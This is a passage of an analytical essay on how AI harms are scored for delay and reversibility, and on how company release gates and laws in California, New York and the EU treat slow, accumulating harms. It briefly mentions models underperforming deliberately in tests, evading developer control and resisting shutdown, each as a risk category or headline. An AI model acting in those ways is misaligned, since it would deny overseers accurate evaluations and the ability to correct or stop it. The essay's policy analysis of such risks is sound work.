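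The weights determine how much a biased result lowers a model's overall score. HALF uses twelve datasets, six severe, three moderate and three mild, with a total weight of 27. A model that scores 0.1 lower on one severe dataset loses about 1.1 points out of 100 overall, compared with 0.7 for a moderate one and 0.4 for a mild one. Readers cannot tell from the overall score whether a use was weighted for irreversibility, for speed or for the people it affects.

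Mekky and colleagues put recruitment in the severe tier partly because of long-term damage to careers, and education in the moderate tier because pupils have other teachers and later chances to catch up. That is plausible, but it assumes a degree of reversibility that few researchers have measured. The Turkish school experiment, for example, did not test it. Scoring reversibility separately would make this assumption explicit, so assessors could revise it after a later study without reassessing the whole tier.

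| Scale | Onset latency | Reversibility | How the assessor combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Klinke and Renn** | Separate criterion, longer is worse | Separate criterion | Assigns one of six classes |
| **Canada's questionnaire** | Not covered in the completed form | Separate question, next to one on duration | Adds points into one total |
| **UN Guiding Principles** | Not part of severity | Separate criterion | Judges it together with scale and scope |
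| **Mekky and colleagues** | Considered, immediate is worse | Considered | Assigns one of three weights |

### Whether the two vary independently

Delay and reversibility need separate axes because slow harms are not always irreversible, nor fast ones always reversible. The Uber crash was fast but fatal, and doctors who gradually lose skill while using AI may recover it after a period without it.

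Klinke and Renn's remark that some criteria are "tightly coupled" in practice is a fair objection. But duration and reversibility, the two attributes that Canada's questionnaire covers, are coupled almost by definition, since a harm lasts if nobody can undo it and it doesn't fade by itself. Adding points for both comes close to counting one fact twice. Latency isn't logically tied to reversibility in this way, because when a harm appears doesn't determine whether people can repair it.

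A long delay before a harm is noticed can still make it harder to reverse. A junior doctor who relies on a tool for a month has probably lost little that practice won't restore, but after five years without practice much more may be gone. An assessor can only express this by recording both delay and reversibility and stating how one depends on the other, so a single axis isn't preferable even when the two are strongly correlated. But when they are correlated, it is a mistake to treat the two scores as independent evidence.

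It is still unclear how closely latency and reversibility are related in AI harms. Hardly any studies have measured both for the same harm, so the argument that they are independent rests on definitions and individual cases.

### Whether they call for different responses

Klinke and Renn only partly support the common argument for separate axes, that delay calls for surveillance and irreversibility for precaution. They do recommend precaution for irreversible Pandora risks, in the form of substitutes and containment. But for delayed Cassandra risks they recommend long-term responsibility, because experts already know what is coming and the difficulty is getting anyone to act. They propose monitoring and early-warning systems mainly for Cyclops and Pythia risks, where probability or damage is uncertain.

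The size of slow AI harms is usually uncertain, and the delay before they appear prolongs that uncertainty. Monitoring is a reasonable response because it can reduce the uncertainty. If a developer already knew that a tool would erode its users' skills after two years, monitoring them for two years to confirm it would be a poor use of the time.

Whether monitoring is enough to manage a slow harm depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Suppose two writing assistants both weaken their users' skills after a year, but a month's practice reverses the loss from the first, while the loss from the second is permanent. The developer of the first could reasonably sell it and test users' skills regularly. For the second, the same tests would protect later users but not help those whose results revealed the harm, so the developer should limit how many people use it, or change the design, before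 the results come in.

If an assessor gave each assistant a single score of "high", nobody could tell from the scores which needed stricter treatment. A written explanation underneath would help people who read it, but in a system like Canada's, the score determines which safeguards apply.

### Latency has no fixed sign

Anyone who scores delay on its own axis has to decide whether a short or a long delay is worse. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, treats speed as making a harm worse because a fast harm may outpace the measures against it. Mekky and colleagues also rank immediate harm above cumulative harm, and a harm meets one criterion in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities if it is either instantaneous or irremediable. Klinke and Renn instead treat a long delay as making a risk worse.

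These positions are compatible because fast and slow harms can be hard to stop for different reasons. People may recognise a very fast harm at once and still be unable to stop it, while with a very slow one they may have plenty of time to respond but no warning, or one they find easy to ignore.

Delay can also be an advantage. Klinke and Renn themselves hope for "more forgiving technologies" that tolerate human error and leave enough time to counteract it. If a pension office discovers in March that its new software will miscalculate payments from the following January, it has about ten months to fix the fault before anyone loses money. The delay helps only if someone discovers the fault in time and the wait doesn't add victims whom the office can no longer help. A scale that automatically adds or subtracts points for delay will get some cases wrong.

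### Counting lasting harm

A simple model shows how the quantities interact. For a harm that affects some share of each month's new users:

lasting cases = new users per month × harm rate × irreparable share × months until withdrawal

The number of months until withdrawal is the time before the harm begins, plus the time it then goes undetected, plus the time the developer takes to respond. The irreparable share is the proportion of harmed users whom nobody can restore to their earlier condition.

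A hypothetical assistant gains 10 million new users a month and harms 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people. A quarter never recover, so each month of new users adds 2,500 lasting cases. The harm takes 12 months to appear, tracing it to the assistant takes another 6, and the developer needs 2 more to withdraw the assistant. Over those 20 months, the number of lasting cases reaches 50,000. If the same harm appeared and led to withdrawal within 0.2 months, about six days, there would be 500 lasting cases.

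These figures rest on several assumptions. New users arrive at a steady rate, and the harm rate and irreparable share stay the same. Withdrawal ends all exposure, which would be false for a model with published weights. Most importantly, the first use determines whether a person will be harmed, even if they stop using the assistant before any symptom appears, which is roughly how asbestos works.

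Many suspected AI harms probably require continued use. Someone who gives up a writing assistant after three weeks is unlikely to lose the ability to write a year later. If the harm appears only after 12 months of continuous use and the developer withdraws the assistant in month 20, only people who joined in the first 8 months have used it for long enough. The total is now 2,500 × 8, or 20,000 lasting cases. Those 8 months are the detection lag plus the response time, so onset latency no longer affects the total. If the harm took 24 months to appear, the developer would withdraw the assistant in month 32, and the total would still be 20,000.

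So onset latency makes the total worse when a short exposure is enough to cause the harm later. When the harm requires continued use, latency alone adds no cases, and early warning signs during that time could let the developer act before anyone is harmed. In both versions, each extra month of detection lag adds 2,500 lasting cases, so detection lag is a better candidate than onset latency for an axis on which longer is always worse.

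#### Why the factors multiply

The factors multiply because each one applies to what the previous ones leave. The harm rate applies only to people who use the assistant, and the irreparable share only to those it harms. If every harmed user can recover fully, there are no lasting cases, however long the assistant stays on the market. (Temporary suffering still matters, but it needs a separate count.)

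A sum of scores behaves differently. Suppose an assistant has the same number of users and the same harm rate as before, and an assessor rates the delay and irreversibility of its harms from 1 to 5 each and adds the two ratings.

| Months until withdrawal | Irreparable share | Scores added | Lasting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 3 + 3 = 6 | 50,000 |

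All three get the same score, even though their outcomes range from no lasting cases to 50,000. Adding points could work if each point stood for a fixed multiple, such as ten times as many cases, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But an assessor who chooses scores from verbal descriptions has no reason to expect the steps to be that regular, and no finite number of points on such a scale can represent zero.

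Because the two factors multiply, the benefit of faster detection also depends on reversibility. Halving the 20-month delay prevents 25,000 lasting cases if a quarter of the harmed users never recover, but only 1,000 if 1% never recover. An organisation with a limited monitoring budget should therefore want to know how reversible slow harms are before deciding which to watch most closely.

The product is useful for ranking, but like any single score it hides differences that an assessor can see by keeping the separate entries. A withdrawal after 20 months with a 25% irreparable share gives 50,000 lasting cases, and so does one after 5 months with a 100% share. In the first case, most people recover and the main failure is the long wait, so better monitoring is an obvious remedy. In the second, nobody recovers and five months is already fairly quick, so the developer would have to admit fewer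 users at the start.

### Arbitrary weights and false precision

Sceptics of such scales can point out that the numbers are partly invented. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canadian officials decide how many points a question is worth by judging how significant it is relative to the others. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their tiers involve subjective judgement and say that users can adjust the weights. Adding more axes could add more such numbers.

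This is a good argument against adding up many finely graded scores, but a weaker one against recording latency and reversibility separately. A profile such as "appears after about a year, recovery untested" needs no weights until someone has to rank the harm against others. Combining everything at the start also requires weights, and makes it harder for others to disagree with them.

The lasting-harm formula could easily seem more precise than it is. If the true harm rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the total for the 20-month case could be anywhere from 5,000 to 500,000. The comparison between the slow and fast cases is more reliable. As long as both have the same harm rate and irreparable share, the slow case produces 100 times as many lasting harms, whatever the rate is. But the formula counts harms, not their severity, so it doesn't show that slow harms are generally worse. If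 each fast harm were 100 times as serious as each slow one, the two totals would be equally bad. The formula is also a poor model of a single large accident. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and its damage didn't depend on the number of new users.

The evidence can probably support only coarse bands. Onset latency could be scored as days, months or years, and repair as complete, partial or impossible. Two axes with three bands each give nine combinations, which is manageable, whereas Klinke and Renn's eight criteria would give 256 even with two values each. Detection lag could become a third axis once a system is in use and the lag can be measured. Each axis also needs a separate entry for "unknown", because the reversibility of most suspected AI harms is unknown, and an assessor who has to choose a band will be tempted to record missing evidence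 as low risk.

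## Which harms can stop a release at AI companies

A risk score affects a deployment decision only if some rule connects the two. A release gate is a rule under which a test result or risk finding blocks a deployment or attaches conditions to it. Many large AI developers have written gates for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a shared element. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company added new protections. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

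OpenAI has also published the conditions a risk must meet before the company will set a threshold for it, and one condition concerns speed and reversibility.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories" of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

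To become a tracked category, a risk must meet all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can describe a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
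4. Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome has happened, either people feel its severe harms at once, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The risk of a fast harm can delay a release. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them, and that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and judged the safeguards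 good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking functions initially limited to a group of testers.

OpenAI slowed development in response to both the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part, and the early evidence about Astra's abilities. It then went from a suspicion to a firm rating in less than four weeks. Tests that short would not have detected the decline in skill at the hospital.

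OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, mainly to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still covers the same three categories.

### What the "or" does

A risk meets OpenAI's fifth criterion if it is fast, irreparable or both, so the criterion excludes only harms that are slow and repairable. OpenAI would not track a gradual loss of writing skill that a month of practice reversed, however many people it affected. If a company has to exclude one combination of speed and reversibility, this is the right one, because waiting to act on these harms does the least damage. Since a risk can qualify on speed or irreparability alone, OpenAI also avoids the problem of adding up points for the two.

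OpenAI judges whether a harm is "instantaneous" from when the outcome happens, not from when people start using the model. An attack would still count if a terrorist had spent two years building the weapon with a model's help. On the same reading, so might the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, in which institutions weaken for years and then fail after a modest shock. Fading skill has no such moment, so the criterion is hardest to meet for harms like this that never produce a sudden event, rather than for all harms that take a long time to arrive.

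A slow harm that nobody can repair meets the fifth criterion but still has to meet the second. OpenAI tracks one such harm, AI self-improvement, partly because it is "potentially irremediable", since AI research could speed up so much that people lose track of new dangers. Either of two indicators is enough to reach the Critical threshold. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI can therefore act on the leading indicator without waiting for the lagging one.

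This gate is weaker at the lower of its thresholds, High. There, the framework calls for tighter security against self-improvement risks, but not for the safeguards against misuse that the other two categories require before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first of its externally deployed models to reach High for self-improvement.

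Loss of skill has no obvious leading indicator of this kind, because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. In the Turkish school experiment, the plain chatbot and the one that gave hints both ran on GPT-4, but only the plain one lowered students' exam scores. A test of GPT-4's mathematical ability would have given both products the same score, so a developer has to test the finished product with people to tell them apart.

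OpenAI has not published an assessment of skill loss under its five criteria. Applying its wording gives roughly this result:

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Skill loss that practice reverses | Skill loss that nothing reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no study has shown it |
| **Measurable** | Yes | Not by testing capabilities alone | Not by testing capabilities alone |
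| **Severe** | Yes | Only if very widespread | Only if very widespread |
| **Net new** | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Yes, people feel it at once | No | Yes, no remedy exists |

A slow harm rarely has a death toll, but it could still meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which does not require the damage to come from one event. If ten million workers each lost $20,000 in earnings because their skills had faded, the total would be $200 billion, which is within the range OpenAI names. It would be hard to show that AI had caused the losses. Whether the harm is net new is also arguable, because people were losing skills to calculators and satellite navigation long before 2021, though no single tool then could replace practice in so many kinds of work.

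The last two columns differ only in whether people can recover, and usually nobody knows that in advance. Researchers find out by following people who have stopped using the system, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did. So a developer tends to learn after the release whether people can recover, which is the fact that could get a slow harm past the fifth criterion.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

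OpenAI used to assess how persuasive its models were before releasing them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company had also promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, so a high rating for persuasion could have blocked a launch. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the replacements: rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

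OpenAI gives two reasons. It believes many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it says persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria.

It does not say which criterion they fail. They may fail on severity, since the same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm and a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. They may also fail on measurability. Persuasion may not be net new either, because propagandists could already persuade people without AI in 2021, although AI makes tailored propaganda much cheaper. On the fifth criterion, a voter who slowly comes to believe something false can later change her mind, but the result of the election she voted in will normally stand.

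OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion from the harms that can stop a release would show what evidence could bring it back. If the harms seemed too small, OpenAI should reconsider when studies find larger effects. If they were too hard to measure, better tests would be enough. But if OpenAI dropped persuasion because its harms are slow and can be repaired, neither would help, and someone would have to show that the effects cannot be undone.

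OpenAI also had the milder option of moving persuasion to the framework's "research categories", which cover capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, such as a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI commits to studying these capabilities and may later promote them to tracked categories. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research categories in the same revision, but not persuasion.

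Goldman and Kahn quote several experts who objected to the decision in written comments. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy organisations, argued that it ignores context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI and in authoritarian states. Her criticism also applies to the severity bar, since a harm concentrated in a vulnerable group may never reach a threshold set for whole populations. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people identify manipulated media, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems come closer to posing them.

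An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable. He said manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. He has a point about ambiguity, because in research that Goldman and Kahn mention, conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A persuasive model may do good or harm depending on what it persuades people of, so a threshold for persuasive ability alone would also apply to models that correct false beliefs.

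### Manipulation without a threshold

Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI says the document explains how the company meets emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

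The severity threshold is much lower here. Following the law, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Its general rule is that if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model without further protections.

OpenAI judges whether a model is acceptable by reviewing it against tiers of capability. This document recognises harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that such risks may be best addressed by monitoring after deployment. A developer could still decide that a model was too manipulative to release, but no test result defined in this document would require it to.

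OpenAI says it has no tiers for manipulation because the field is young. That is true, but its tiers for loss of control are also largely exploratory, and it has published three, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. It could do the same for manipulation. A first tier might describe a model no more persuasive than a skilled human writer, and a higher tier might describe one that shifts people's beliefs on important decisions far more than such a writer can. Provisional tiers would probably need several revisions, but they would give critics specific definitions to dispute.

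OpenAI also treats uncertainty differently for different harms. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This resembles the precaution that Klinke and Renn recommend when nobody knows how large a risk is. For manipulation, uncertainty has so far been a reason not to set a threshold, so OpenAI cannot apply the same caution there.

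### Other companies' rules

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about manipulation, and in September 2025 added it to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this level as powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts. When a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, the company must complete a safety case review before launching it externally, with a detailed analysis showing that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

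This definition fits gradual harm better than OpenAI's fifth criterion does. It refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", so no single conversation has to be harmful, and it doesn't require the harm to be fast or irreparable. But it requires harm at a severe scale, and it covers misuse. It would apply to a propagandist who uses a model to wear down voters' trust over months, but probably not to a friendly assistant that makes people dependent without anyone intending it.

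Google's decision also weakens the claim that companies cannot test for manipulation before release. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative saying that Google DeepMind has developed a new suite of manipulation evaluations, including some with human participants. Such tests can show whether a model shifts people's beliefs during a study. Because the results are only a surrogate for effects on a population over a year, companies have reason to be cautious about the threshold, but this doesn't justify having no threshold at all.

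Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, includes a second kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", meant to help the company spot less extreme risks sooner in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes these levels but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The levels address the severity of a harm more than its timing, and even a very large harm can take years to develop, while a less extreme one can be sudden. An earlier warning level therefore helps with slow harms only if the company also measures something that changes early.

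Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, written risk reports and external review of those reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the basic design principle of the third version, and says that the change from the second broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A written report can, in principle, discuss a harm for which nobody has a test score. But relying less on thresholds makes it harder for outsiders to predict what would stop a release, or to tell afterwards whether the company should have stopped one.

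Anthropic's broader account of how it assesses harms, published in 2025, comes closer to addressing slow harms. It covers psychological, economic and societal harms and harms to people's autonomy, as well as physical ones, and lists duration among the factors to consider. But it is meant to guide judgement across many product decisions, and it sets no level of lasting harm at which Anthropic must hold back a model.

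The words "instantaneous or irremediable" came from Meta, whose Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly informed OpenAI's criteria, as OpenAI acknowledges. Meta's list has four of OpenAI's five criteria, with "catastrophic" in place of "severe", and OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be measurable. This addition makes it harder for slow harms to qualify, because under Meta's list an irreparable harm could qualify before anyone had built a test for it.

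### The case for correcting slow harms later

The companies have good reasons for keeping most slow harms out of their release gates. A gate needs a result that determines whether a model can be released. A rule against releasing any model that might weaken somebody's skills would block every useful assistant, and a vague rule would leave staff to argue over each launch, probably under commercial pressure. OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable makes its decisions more predictable and lets employees and outsiders check whether it followed its own rule.

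Developers can also correct many slow harms by watching what happens after release and updating the model, an approach often called iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example. On October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80% compared with the August 15 version. Blocking the release until OpenAI had solved the problem would also have withheld the model's other benefits.

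The Turkish experiment supports the approach too. Making the chatbot give hints, without changing the underlying model, removed most of the harm to learning, and the researchers could discover this only by letting students use both versions. OpenAI also treats past deployments as an important source of evidence about existing kinds of risk, but it makes an exception for new, severe risks, which may need safeguards before any harm has happened.

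Some harms are also beyond any single developer's control. If firms hire fewer junior staff because several AI products together can do the work, holding back one of those products changes little. Governments have options that a developer lacks, such as funding training or changing taxes. OpenAI (2026) accordingly lists education, workforce transition and deepfakes among its public policy priorities. On persuasion, it cites its work on a technical standard for labelling the origin of media and its support for related state laws.

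### When correction comes too late

Updating a model does not undo the harm an earlier version has done. A better chatbot next term may be enough for a student who learned little in one term. But a dosimetrist who has lost speed needs practice, which the next version of the planning tool may make even rarer. In the Dutch benefits scandal, correcting the system after journalists exposed it could not by itself make up for what families had already gone without.

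Correction also requires someone to notice the harm. The failures behind the GPT-5 update were comparatively easy to find because a poor reply to a distressed person appears in the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests in this area have focused on emergencies. A model that always answers well, and so gives its user no reason to practise a skill, produces no bad replies to count. The update therefore shows that developers can fix visible faults quickly after release, but it is weaker evidence that they can fix harms visible only in the user.

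Frequent releases make slow harms harder to notice. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and the one for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 75 days later. At that pace, someone whose skills faded over nine months would have used three or four versions before anyone could measure the loss. Each new version is a chance to correct a harm, but no version stays in use long enough for researchers to trace the harm to it.

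Updates also don't reach people who keep running an old version from published weights. Even when a company keeps control of its model, users may have become too attached to the old version, or too dependent on it, to accept the change easily.

The argument for correcting slow harms later is therefore strong where the harm is reversible, the developer is looking for it and the update reaches the people affected. OpenAI's fifth criterion partly reflects the need for reversibility, because it excludes a slow harm only if people can repair it, but none of OpenAI's criteria requires anyone to check whether a harm can be repaired. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of mental-health conversations, but they are in a chapter on health, separate from the preparedness assessment that can hold up a launch.

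A gate for slow harms could attach conditions to a release instead of delaying it until the evidence was in. These conditions could go in the justification that the governance framework already requires OpenAI to write when it accepts a model's remaining risk. That justification must include the foreseeable circumstances in which it would no longer hold. For a tutoring product, one such circumstance could be a fall in students' scores when they work without it. OpenAI would then have to decide before the launch how large a fall would count, who would measure it and what the company would do in response.

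## How laws treat single incidents and accumulating harm

The threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, comes from legislation. A company can rewrite its own release rules, but legal definitions determine which harms it has to assess and report, and a court may later decide which ones it has to pay for. Several of the new AI laws define harm as an event, which suits incidents like break-ins but makes it hard to cover losses that build up with no clear date.

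### Fifty deaths at once

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things in it:

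- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on this definition. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risks and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also summarise those assessments by the time it releases a new one. If a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. (The bar is lower if a developer loses control of a model or somebody gets unauthorised access to its weights. One injury is then enough for a report.)

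Suppose a model helps an attacker release a nerve agent in a railway station, and 60 people die that afternoon. SB 53 covers this. Now suppose an assistant gives subtly bad advice to people with heart disease, and five of them die each month for a year, in different towns. This also causes 60 deaths, but each is a separate incident, and SB 53 has no provision for counting them together.

Deleting the words "single incident" would change less than one might expect, because other obstacles would remain. Medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct, so even 60 deaths from it on one day wouldn't count. The financial threshold covers only damage to property, which probably excludes wages that workers never earn because their skills have faded.

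An earlier draft was broader. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it set the threshold at 100 people. A year of bad advice from one assistant might have counted as a course of conduct. Anyone who now argues that a year of scattered deaths is one incident will have to explain why the final law omits "course of conduct". The law's built-in review will not help much either. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but the review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

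California had good reasons for a narrow test. An incident has a date from which to count 15 days, and people can usually agree on whether it happened. If the law covered every death to which a popular assistant may have contributed, developers would have to estimate how many of a year's heart attacks their assistants contributed to, and nobody can do that reliably yet. In its findings, the legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers it had in mind, and the definition fits those. It becomes a problem if a company treats the definition as a complete list of the severe harms worth assessing.

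New York's RAISE Act began with its own wording and then moved towards California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the act as covering "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages and giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says developers must now publish a framework for "catastrophic risk", as in California, instead of a protocol against critical harm.

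New York has most likely adopted the single-incident limit along with the term, since MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that wording from California's similar law replaced much of the original text. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new state office will have the power to make rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office might use that power to ask developers for more information about gradual harms, but it could not normally rewrite a definition in the statute.

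### The EU's code, step by step

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

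Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, a developer starts by listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples include harms to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, so the list can include slow harms.

The developer then looks at the nature of each risk. One of the three essential characteristics is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which can be hard to show for slow harms. The chatbot that lowered Turkish students' exam scores ran on GPT-4, which is now far from the frontier. If ordinary models also erode skills, a developer can argue that the harm isn't specific to its new model, even if that model reaches many more people.

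Appendix 1.2.2 lists six other characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. One is "high velocity", meaning the risk can materialise quickly. Another is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. The other four are about a model's capability, its reach, chain reactions, and a few actors or events causing disproportionate damage.

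Speed and reversibility are separate items here, so a developer can record that a harm is both slow and irreversible, which is hard to do on Canada's single scale of impact levels. But neither being slow nor being hard to notice counts towards a risk. Speed and reversibility are also no longer separate at the next step, where the developer only has to estimate probability and severity, for example as "unlikely" and "high". Irreversibility can then affect the result only as part of severity.

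The developer must assess four specified risks, in addition to any others on its list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation most clearly includes gradual harm, because its definition mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect over many turns of conversation. However, the definition refers to "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot whose users become dependent on it without anyone planning this.

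For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The code allows other criteria only for risks outside these four. OpenAI signed the code, but its governance framework has no tiers for manipulation, which seems hard to reconcile with the code.

Under the code, if a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A slow harm could therefore block a release in principle, but evidence of it would rarely arrive in time, since the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations.

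### Deadlines that run from awareness

Once a model is in use, the signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights** | 5 days |
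| **A death** | 10 days |
| **Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law** | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the suspicious activity on its systems to Hugging Face on July 20, so if the five-day limit applied to that break-in, the first report would have been due by July 25.

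These deadlines still work when a harm has a long onset latency. If a company learns in 2029 that a model it released in 2026 has contributed to someone's serious mental illness, it has 15 days from then to report it, and it can give approximate start and end dates if the real ones are unclear. Detection lag is a bigger problem, since a company that never becomes aware of a harm never has to report it. To try to prevent this, the European Commission's chapter tells signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report harm. These are good ways to learn about an event, but someone who doesn't know that an assistant has affected them won't report it.

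Signatories also have to monitor their models after release. The code defines post-market monitoring as running from when a model goes on the market until the company withdraws it. If a company withdraws a model after 18 months and its harms take 24 months to appear, the company can follow the rule and still stop monitoring six months before they do.

How much this matters depends on how the harm works. If the harm develops only with continued use, most of the affected people will probably have moved on to the company's next model, which it still has to monitor. The company may then see the harm, though it could easily blame the wrong version. If a short exposure is enough to cause harm later, the people at risk may no longer be using any of the company's products. Retiring a model has even less effect if its weights are published, because people can go on using it.

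The record-keeping requirements last longer. Signatories must keep a model's technical documentation for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and their records of a serious incident for at least five years. An investigator in 2034 could still find out how a 2026 model worked and how its developer had tested it, but she might have no information about its users after it was retired. A better rule would continue the monitoring for a set period after retirement, at least for harms that the developer has reason to expect will appear late.

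### A harm without a malfunction

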